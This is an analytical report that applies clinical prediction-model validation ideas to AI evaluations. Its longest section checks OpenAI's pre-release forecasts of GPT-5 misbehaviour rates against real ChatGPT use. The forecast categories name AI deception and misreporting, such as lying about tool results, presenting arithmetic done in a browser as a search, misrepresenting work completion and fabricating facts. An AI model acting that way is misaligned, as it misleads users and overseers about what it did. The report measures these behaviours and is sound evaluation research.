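In the published scores, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies wrong answers to about 22% of all questions and a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. Leaving aside partially correct answers, Claude was right on about 76% of the questions it attempted and Gemini on about 93%. Either model would be calibrated on average if its stated confidence matched its own figure, and overconfident if that confidence were 98%.

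A model can also have a low rate while knowing very little. Artificial Analysis reported that in mid-2026 MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on an earlier version of the test, at 1%. It gave a wrong answer to only one in 100 of the questions it failed to get right. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth on the net score among the 36 they tested.

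*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error, although it hallucinates every time. The hallucination rate is useful to someone who would rather have no answer than a wrong one. To test calibration, the designers of AA-Omniscience would have to ask for a confidence percentage with each answer.

### Benchmark scores as forecasts of real work

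A benchmark score becomes a forecast when someone reads it as a success rate in real use. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that this reading needs assumptions that connect the test to the performance it is supposed to measure. If a score of 80% is taken as an 80% chance of success on every task, evaluators can check only whether the average is right, overall and in each subgroup. They cannot calculate a calibration slope, because that requires predictions that vary between tasks.

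METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, compared maintainers' judgments with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems that uses automated tests to decide whether a model's code works. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written them. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had already adopted, so METR divided the AI's acceptance rates by 68% to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing. The adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests.

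The gap was 18 points for the scikit-learn project and 23 for Sphinx, so a single correction would not suit both. METR cautions that the models had one attempt, whereas a human developer would revise the code after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Weak tests may explain part of the gap. When *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the benchmark's tests, the top-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent dropped to fifth place.

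Scores can be much further off when a person has to use the model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to assess medical scenarios either with one of three language models or by whatever means they would use at home. The models alone, given the full scenario, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly worse than the group using their usual means.

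Transcripts suggest why. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information that the model needed. Models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds or more of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. The models' accuracy on matching medical exam questions was largely unrelated to how well users did. Simulated users, an inexpensive method that a developer could use before release, did better than real users and predicted their results only weakly. The study tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but only another test with people could establish that.

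Evidence about dangerous capabilities shows a similar contrast. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on written and coding questions from about 5% to over 17%. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a physical laboratory to work on tasks that resembled the steps of making a virus. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

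The trial is limited evidence of safety because only nine people finished. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates with and without the models runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled the chance of success. Participants with access to the models also tended to get further through the individual tasks. A large gain on written questions did not produce an equally clear gain in the laboratory, but nine successes are too few for a developer to estimate the real effect precisely.

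Benchmarks can also underestimate how well a model performs in use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared METR's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its own usage records. On METR's tasks, the model succeeded half the time when the work would take a person two hours. The equivalent figure was about 3.5 hours among Anthropic's business customers and about 19 hours in its consumer app. Users pick tasks they expect to work, and they can break them up and correct mistakes along the way. Claude also judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so some of the difference may come from lenient grading.

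Other studies test whether benchmarks rank models correctly. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) compared 23 open models on four commonsense benchmarks and on eight tasks requiring similar reasoning, such as working out what someone wrongly believes. They tested whether benchmark scores improved predictions of task performance for a model family left out of the analysis, beyond what size and general ability already predicted. The improvement was consistent for only a few of the eight tasks, and performance on sarcasm remained hard to predict. Revised versions of the benchmarks, which correct known flaws, were no better.

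*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed scores on 12 benchmarks, four of which stand in for paid work. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the four did not form a distinct group. A model's other scores helped to predict its results on these four, but those results were also benchmark scores, not measures of performance in paid work.

Correct ranking is a form of discrimination. A benchmark could rank every model correctly and still show success rates twice what users get, like the risk model in the first section that halved every patient's predicted risk. To make a score checkable, a developer would have to add a sentence such as "We expect maintainers to accept 45% of this model's changes to projects of this kind". Few benchmark reports come close. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 16% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing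 models.

### Forecast rates and classifier scores

A forecast of how often a model will misbehave is already a prediction about use after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) contains forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, which the company registered in advance and later compared with real conversations. Each forecast is a single rate, so checking calibration by subgroup would need a separate forecast for each language or type of use.

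A safety classifier is a model that scores messages for signs of harm, often from 0 to 1. The score looks like a probability, but developers can use it just to rank messages and block those above a threshold. A score that was calibrated on the test data can overstate the probability of harm when harmful messages are rarer in use.

Suppose half the messages in the test data are harmful and a score of 0.9 is calibrated there. The odds of harm at that score are 9 to 1. If only one in 1,000 real messages is harmful, and harmful and harmless messages otherwise look the same as before, the odds become

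9 × (1 ÷ 999) ≈ 0.009

A score of 0.9 then means a probability of about 0.9%. In a language where one in 100 messages is harmful, the same score means about 8%. The classifier would rank messages equally well in both languages, so a developer who reported only the c statistic would miss the difference. Recalibrating the scores in each language could correct this if reviewers can label enough messages accurately.

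### Can a verdict be calibrated?

Many safety evaluations end in a verdict, for example that a model poses a low risk of helping someone to build a weapon. There is a strong argument that a single verdict of this kind cannot be calibrated:

1. Calibration compares a probability with a frequency. With one release, the observed frequency can only be 0 or 100%, so even a correct forecast of 5% would not match it.
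2. "Low risk" does not state a probability. One reader may take it to mean 1% and another 10%, and either could say afterwards that events had borne it out.
3. The verdict affects the outcome. If a developer judges the risk to be high and withholds the model, nobody learns whether the harm would have occurred.

The claim "capability ruled out" is easier to refute. It implies a probability close to zero, so one convincing demonstration of the capability would be strong evidence against it. A lack of demonstrations is weaker evidence for the claim, since perhaps nobody tried hard enough to produce one.

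Forecasters can still be scored on events that happen only once, as long as they make many forecasts. Each conjecture in the study by Khaitan and colleagues was a different problem, yet the 87 probabilities together showed severe overconfidence. Developers could likewise attach a probability, a deadline and a test to each verdict, such as "a 20% chance that an outside team gets past these safeguards within six months of release". Making the forecasts conditional on release would partly answer the third objection, although forecasts for models that developers withheld would still go unscored.

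This answers the objections in principle, but the difficulty then is getting enough data. If ten developers each released five models a year, with four such verdicts per model, there would be 200 verdicts a year. By the formula used earlier for subgroups, estimating the O/E ratio to within about 20% takes about 460 verdicts, or a little over two years' worth, if the event happens 20% of the time. If it happens 1% of the time, the same precision takes about 11,400 verdicts, or 57 years' worth.

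Gross errors would show up sooner. If 200 verdicts each gave a probability of 1%, and those probabilities were right and the outcomes independent, the chance of ten or more of the events happening would be less than one in 10,000. But the outcomes may not be independent, because models from the same developer often share flaws and one new attack might defeat several at once. A good record on frequent, visible failures would also be only indirect evidence about catastrophes, for which nobody can wait to collect enough outcomes. Developers' stated probabilities are worth asking for because they would make their judgement of ordinary risks testable, but a claim that catastrophe is unlikely needs other evidence.

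### Translating the clinical terms

In a study of heart disease, the risk model makes the prediction and the patient supplies the outcome. AI evaluations can blur this division. When a language model states its confidence, the same system produces both the prediction and the answer that a grader marks, and retraining can change both at once. When a developer forecasts a rate of misbehaviour, the developer's forecasting method takes the place of the risk model, and the AI system's behaviour is the thing it predicts. The other terms translate with varying success:

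| Clinical term | AI counterpart | Where the translation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | One answer, task or conversation; for a verdict, a whole release | Repeated answers to one question are not independent, and releases are few |
| Predictor | Language, topic, length of task, model settings | A benchmark score describes the model, so it cannot separate risky tasks from safe ones |
| Predicted risk | Stated confidence, forecast rate or recalibrated classifier score | Hallucination rates and most verdicts give no probability; a benchmark score gives one only if someone states what it implies for real use |
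| Outcome | A grader's label, or an event after release | Graders may disagree, and some misbehaviour leaves no record like a death certificate |
| Hospital | A product, customer or country in which people use the model | One update can change the system everywhere at once, and users can change what they ask of it |
| Subgroup | Users of one language, people of one age band, one type of task | Developers often do not know users' age or health, and some uses appear only after release |

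## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour, read as a validation study

Forecasts of misbehaviour are the AI evaluation results most like clinical risk predictions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI made and checked such forecasts for the company's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). OpenAI announced the results in June that year.

### How deployment simulation works

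Deployment simulation has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the company does not yet track.
4. Fix the list of categories and the grading instructions for each, then measure how often each occurs in the simulated replies. These rates are the forecasts.
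5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, an earlier OpenAI model, and it judged only the last reply in each conversation. If it flagged 20 of 200,000 simulated replies as violent, the forecast would be about 10 per 100,000. The exact formula is (K + ½) ÷ (N + 1), where K is the number of flagged replies and N is the total number of replies, so even a category with no flagged replies gets a forecast slightly above zero.

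Unlike hand-written test prompts, the replayed conversations represent how people have been using the product, and models seldom classify them as tests. But the method simulates only one reply, so it does not capture how users adapt to the new model during a conversation. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.

### The data and the baselines

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, they replayed conversations from a sample of about 200,000 conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2. They checked the forecasts against about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. They made similar forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but only in retrospect.

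All the conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats, employees' conversations, conversations with attached files, and everything from ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, and other companies' software built on OpenAI's models.

The forecasts covered 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results or "calculator hacking", in which the model uses the web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search.

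The researchers compared the forecasts with two baselines. One predicted that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The other used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Failure rates on these prompts are much higher than in ordinary use, so the researchers converted them into forecasts by fitting a line to three earlier models' results on logarithmic scales. They could do this for only nine categories, all of disallowed content.

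They scored each forecast p by how well it fitted the N real replies, K of which the grader flagged:

score = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

A lower score is better. The score is proper, since no forecast scores better on average than the true rate. Common kinds of misbehaviour affect the average score most because they produce more cases.

To test whether simulation beat a baseline, the researchers calculated the difference between the two methods' scores in each category. If the methods were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one. The researchers therefore recalculated the average difference with every possible combination of plus and minus signs, about a million for 20 categories. The p value is the share of combinations that favour simulation at least as much as the real results.

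### How accurate the forecasts were

Simulation's most favourable result was in predicting the direction of change. Nine categories and three new models gave 27 changes to predict, and in 13 of them the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation got the direction right in 12 of those 13, compared with seven for the hard prompts. An online summary, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, attributes this result to the GPT-5.4 study, but only four of the 13 changes involved GPT-5.4. The other nine forecasts were retrospective.

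Simulation and the hard prompts gave different predictions for five of the 13 changes, and simulation was right each time. Three of the five concerned extremism. The hard prompts had not produced extremist content from any of the models, so the prediction based on them was no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Excluding extremism, simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven. For the 14 smaller changes, the hard prompts were right in nine cases and simulation in eight.

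Simulation also forecast GPT-5.4's actual rates better than the hard prompts did in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The hard prompts were a fairly easy baseline to beat, since their forecasts came from a line fitted to three models, which can be far off. For non-violent wrongdoing, the line forecast 0.7 per 100,000 replies and simulation forecast 12.0. The actual rate was 11.4.

The forecast of no change was harder to beat. Simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). Three categories largely decided the result:

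| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would become about three times as common, an increase that could not have been predicted from the previous rate. But it lost about as much accuracy as it gained there by forecasting a large fall in fabricated facts. It also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but the rate tripled.

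OpenAI emphasises that simulation beat the forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But selecting those categories favours simulation, because a forecast of no change is wrong by at least that factor in each of them, and nobody knows before release which categories will change. Simulation was closer in only three of the nine more stable categories.

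Across all 60 forecasts for the three models, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some categories are about 100 times as common as others for every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation forecasts and 0.87 when the previous model's rates are used as the forecast. Correlation also does not measure calibration, since halving every forecast would leave it unchanged.

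The researchers also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 or more, and an automated search of real conversations found none. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 would contain about 20 cases on average, with only a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. The conclusion depends on the search never missing a behaviour that occurs at least ten times. The main evidence for this is that the search would have found calculator hacking in simulated conversations before GPT-5.1's release, which is encouraging but covers only one fairly common behaviour.

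### Which forecasts came before release

The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026. They later made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, more than six weeks after release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April.

After seeing the outcomes, they found two errors in the baselines. They had miscalculated the estimates from the hard prompts, and they had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The table shows how the results changed at each stage:

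| | Against "same rate as the last model" | Against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, 6 March | Better in 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | Better in 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Revised forecasts, 20 April | Better in 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | Better in 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After correcting the baselines | Better in 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | Better in 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The researchers reported both corrections even though they made simulation look worse, which is a good reason to trust their account. They also warn against treating the final comparison with the hard prompts as confirmatory. OpenAI's announcement calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts "pre-registered" without mentioning the revision.

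Even the first registration may have come slightly after release. Williams and colleagues call it "prerelease", but their measurement period started on 12 March, seven days after deployment, which puts the release on 5 March. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has that date too. It is better evidence of what the company knew at the time, because it includes forecasts for the 11 categories of disallowed content. Subtracting its published percentages from 100% gives the rates in the first column:

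| Cases per 100,000 replies | Forecast published at release | Revised forecast | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 47.1 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 46.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 9.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| All 11 categories | 181.0 | 221.5 | 311.5 |

The O/E ratio for the 11 categories together was 1.72 with the forecasts published at release and 1.41 with the revised ones. The comparison is rough because the measurements may have changed in between. For example, the system card gives GPT-5.2's rate of sexual content as 59.5 per 100,000, while the later paper gives 88.7.

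The system card concluded that the release was "unlikely to produce very significant increases" in misbehaviour, without defining how large an increase would be very significant. By the paper's figures, the rates for five of the 20 categories more than doubled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. All five remained rare, and the most common, lying about tools, occurred in about 0.2% of replies.

The revised forecasts are a fair test of the method, since the researchers fixed them before seeing the outcomes. But those forecasts could not have influenced the decision to release GPT-5.4. On 5 March, the people making that decision had a less accurate set of forecasts and evidence from earlier models about how far to trust them. Any developer using the method will be in a similar position, because the outcomes needed to check a forecast are only available after release. Before then, the developer can check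 the method's accuracy only on previous models, and it may not be as accurate for a model that people use in new ways.

### O/E ratios by category

The next table uses the revised forecasts, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Forecast | Real rate | O/E ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | about 21 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
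| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.9 | 12.3 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Violence | 11.5 | 13.7 | 1.2 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.00 |
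| Non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 11.4 | 0.95 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 281.2 | 259.1 | 0.92 |
| Stating that it is being tested | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.81 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 22.6 | 17.6 | 0.78 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | 0.73 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 12.1 | 8.3 | 0.69 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 0.67 |
| **Sum** | **1,222** | **1,444** | **1.18** |

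The overall ratio of 1.18 makes the forecasts look better than most of them were. Four common categories account for about 70% of the real cases, and their errors partly cancel. The forecast for fabricated facts was too low by 195 per 100,000, while the forecast for concealing uncertainty was too high by 92. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecasts would have given almost the same overall ratio, 1.20.

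Still, 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the real rate. A developer can use forecasts this accurate to distinguish a problem that affects one reply in 500 from one that affects one in 50,000, but not to predict reliably whether a rare problem will get somewhat better or worse.

Some of the large ratios may be due to chance. Unlike a clinical model's predictions, these forecasts are themselves counts from a sample. A forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 from about 200,000 replies represents only about two simulated cases. When both rates come from samples, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is approximately

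√(1 ÷ simulated cases + 1 ÷ real cases)

The 95% interval for extremism, based on about two simulated cases and 32 real ones, is roughly 0.8 to 15. The interval for self-harm is about 0.3 to 1.4. Both include 1, the value for a correct forecast, so either forecast may have been right. The intervals for fabricated facts (about 2.2 to 2.9) and calculator hacking (about 7 to 65) exclude 1, so chance cannot explain those errors.

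The 20 rows are different outcomes, so they don't show whether the forecasts hold across groups of people, just as testing a model on 20 diseases would not show whether its predictions hold for both women and men. One reply can also fall into several categories, for example if the model invents a tool's result and presents it as fact. The sum therefore counts labels rather than replies, so the share of replies with any misbehaviour could be well below 1.4%.

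### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because people's conversations change. To separate these causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any difference between the simulated and real rates in that test had to come mainly from the simulation.

Imperfect simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main problem was generating the replies with a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT users, and they have since fixed this.

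Changes in real conversations can still make a forecast wrong. In a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week for the same model than it did between models. Part of that variation may come from OpenAI's updates to its models' instructions. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, but no forecast of a single rate can be right for every week.

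In medicine, researchers might recalibrate forecasts with a known bias, and the published figures allow a simple version of this. Simulating GPT-5.2 gave a harassment rate of 37.6 per 100,000, but the real rate was 56.0, which is 1.49 times as high. Multiplying GPT-5.4's harassment forecast by 1.49 raises it from 36.5 to about 54 and lowers the O/E ratio from 1.7 to 1.2. But the same method moves the ratio for non-violent wrongdoing from 0.95 to about 1.4, and for all nine categories with the necessary figures it only improves the ratio from 1.32 to 1.26. Recalibrating on one earlier model would therefore not have fixed the forecasts.

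Simulation is hardest for agents, whose actions depend on files, websites and other tools. Because an unreleased model could do real damage with access to live systems, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 work sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. They gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

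To test realism, the researchers had a third model try to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about the rate expected from guessing. The researchers used this method to forecast GPT-5.5's behaviour inside the company but did not report outcomes to check those forecasts against. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also contains forecasts from simulated Codex sessions, so the company was still using the approach in September 2026.

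### The study against the TRIPOD+AI checklist

OpenAI's researchers had no obligation to follow TRIPOD+AI, but they reported much of what it asks for:

| Item | Reported | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| 3b, target population | ChatGPT conversations with the GPT-5 Thinking models | Users' languages, regions and ages |
| 5a, data sources | Random sampling, dates and exclusions | The share of all use that the exclusions removed |
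| 8a, outcome definition | A short definition of each category | Full grading instructions, and whether grading was consistent across languages |
| 8b, assessors | GPT-5 Thinking | The grader's error rates |
| 10, sample size | The lowest rate at which the search should find a new behaviour | The precision needed for each forecast |
| 12e, performance measures | Scores, multiplicative errors, and a plot of forecast against real rates | O/E ratios, though readers can calculate them |
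| 18c, protocol | A public registration and a history of changes | Nothing major |
| 20c, differences between datasets | The effect of replaying older conversations | A comparison of the topics or languages in them |
| 23a, results | Rates for each category, with standard errors | Results for any group of users |

In some respects the study is better than much of the clinical literature. The researchers froze their forecasts before seeing the outcomes, published a result that did not support their main hypothesis, and compared the forecasts with simple baselines, which clinical researchers often don't do when they test a model.

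But the study does not show whether the forecasts were calibrated for any subgroup. The rate of harassment, for instance, could have been accurate in English and far too low in Hindi. To find out, the researchers would need a table like the following for each category. The numbers are invented, with sample sizes similar to the real study's and a forecast of 200 cases per 100,000 replies in every language:

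| Language | Simulated cases | Real cases | Real rate per 100,000 | O/E ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 240 in 120,000 | 840 in 420,000 | 200 | 1.0 (0.9 to 1.2) |
| Spanish | 32 in 16,000 | 168 in 56,000 | 300 | 1.5 (1.03 to 2.2) |
| Portuguese | 8 in 4,000 | 56 in 14,000 | 400 | 2.0 (0.95 to 4.2) |

Misbehaviour in Portuguese was twice as common as forecast, but the interval for that ratio includes 1. The interval is wide mainly because there were only eight simulated cases, and a developer can fix that before release by replaying more Portuguese conversations. With 120,000 conversations and the same rate, the interval would narrow to about 1.5 to 2.7, which would clearly show that the forecast was too low. For a misbehaviour as rare as self-harm, though, the same table would contain almost no cases outside English.

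The researchers could produce this table for languages and types of task. Age and region would be harder, because OpenAI removed account details to protect users' privacy. OpenAI could attach a broad label, such as an age band, before removing those details.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders cannot repeat the main study because the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues therefore tested a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had received free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

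Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This accuracy is useful to an outside researcher with no other data, but it is weak support for a release decision.

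Outsiders usually cannot see a model's private reasoning either, which can reveal whether a false statement was deliberate. Without the reasoning, the forecasts' average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

The blog post *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives somewhat different figures for the same test. Its average error for misaligned behaviour is 3.6 with the reasoning and 4.0 without it. Sheahan and Carroll attribute such differences to the additional models in their analysis, which also covers o3 and GPT-5. Their list of categories also differs slightly.

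Forecasts from WildChat were much worse for six categories linked to agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 for misaligned behaviour, which covers eight categories, including these six. The two figures probably use different calculations, so the 37 is better read as a sign that the forecasts were poor than as an exact measure. They were probably poor because WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

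Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge the replies. For the 11 models with results on both tests, the ranking closely matched one from Petri, an automated auditing tool developed at Anthropic. But they had no real misbehaviour rates for the other companies' models, so they could compare rankings but not check calibration.

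An outside researcher could sort WildChat by language and publish a separate misbehaviour forecast for each language before a model's release. The researcher could check those forecasts only if the developer published the model's real misbehaviour rates by language.

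## External validation when the population is unknown

OpenAI checked its forecasts on ChatGPT, the product they came from, within weeks of the new model's release. Users and their habits had little time to change, so this was an easy test of the argument's third premise, that an evaluation's sample matches the population of use. Clinical researchers have more experience with harder tests, in which a model moves to a new hospital, country or kind of patient.

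### Three types of external validation

External validation can be temporal, geographical or domain validation, which de Hond, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms*, distinguish by what has changed since researchers developed the model:

| Type | What changes | Clinical example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The date | A hospital tests its model on later patients | Conversations in the same product some months later |
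| Geographical | The place | A model from Manchester, tested in London | Users in a new country, or a new business customer |
| Domain | The clinical context | A model for adults, tested on children | A chat model, tested as an agent that runs code |

Time alone can make a model badly calibrated. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its performance in 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died, an observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio of 0.73. By the end, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6% while deaths had fallen to 2.8%, a ratio of 0.37. Surgeons may have accepted riskier patients because anaesthesia and aftercare had improved. The c statistic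 showed no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only discrimination would have missed the worsening calibration.

Differences between places can be just as large. Researchers tested one model of covid-19 deaths on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The pooled ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) was 0.65, but the 95% prediction interval, which estimates the range for a new group of patients, ran from 0.23 to 1.89. In a new hospital, the model might predict about four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half as many.

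Discrimination also tends to fall in new data. Across 104 models for cardiovascular disease, the median c statistic was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in external validation. About a third of that drop occurred because the new patients, who came from clinical trials, were more similar to one another and so harder to rank.

### Validating for a named use

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no model is ever validated once and for all, because patients and methods of measuring predictors and outcomes differ between places, and both change over time.

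Their most striking example of the second reason is a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays, which had a c statistic of 0.78 on ordinary test data. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, pain and other personal characteristics, the c statistic fell to 0.67. When the patients were also similar in factors such as the scanner used and the urgency of the request, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. The model had apparently relied on how the hospital handled its patients, which could differ at another hospital.

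Using a model can also make its predictions wrong. If doctors successfully treat the patients it identifies as high-risk, fewer of them fall ill, and the model seems to overestimate risk.

Even good results from dozens of hospitals do not guarantee a good result in the next one. Van Calster and colleagues would find such a record reassuring, but would still recommend that a hospital test the model locally before adopting it and monitor it afterwards. They do not take the argument so literally that it rules out confidence in any model.

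*Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) recommends that researchers first name the population and setting in which they intend to use a model, then test it on data that match. Its example is T-MACS, which estimates the chance that an emergency patient with chest pain is having a heart attack. A Manchester hospital that wants to use T-MACS should test it on its own patients, and so should a London hospital. For use throughout Britain, researchers should test it in many hospitals. If the results vary little, they can be more confident about hospitals they did not include. An existing study from Australia and New Zealand, however large, helps little with any of these decisions.

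Under this approach, careful internal validation may be enough without external validation if the development data are plentiful and already represent the target population. When the data do not match that population, Sperrin and colleagues call the difference a "validation gap" and ask researchers to describe it. A gap in time always remains, because people use a model after researchers have tested it.

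### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals often adopt a model before anyone has done such a test. In 2018 Epic released a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs prompt treatment. The model repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published what they described as its first independent validation. By then, 170 of Epic's customers were using the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Those customers ran hundreds of hospitals.

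The researchers analysed 38,455 hospitalisations at one centre between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model was poorly calibrated, and its c statistic was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It raised an alert in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of alerts were correct, so staff would have to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

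The disagreement with Epic's figures came partly from the definition of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's developers identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of the US health authorities and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

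Epic raised different objections in its reply to Fierce Healthcare. It said the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model and had used a relatively low alert threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have raised the share of missed cases above 67%. It could not have changed the c statistic, which does not depend on a threshold. The objection about tuning is stronger, but it supports testing the model locally before relying on it.

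The University of Michigan's later study, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), shows how much the timing of a prediction matters. It describes results for 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. When the researchers included predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before a clinician ordered a blood culture. Hospitals wanted the model for early warning, and 53% is little better than chance. Its predictions seem to have relied on tests and treatments that clinicians order once they suspect sepsis.

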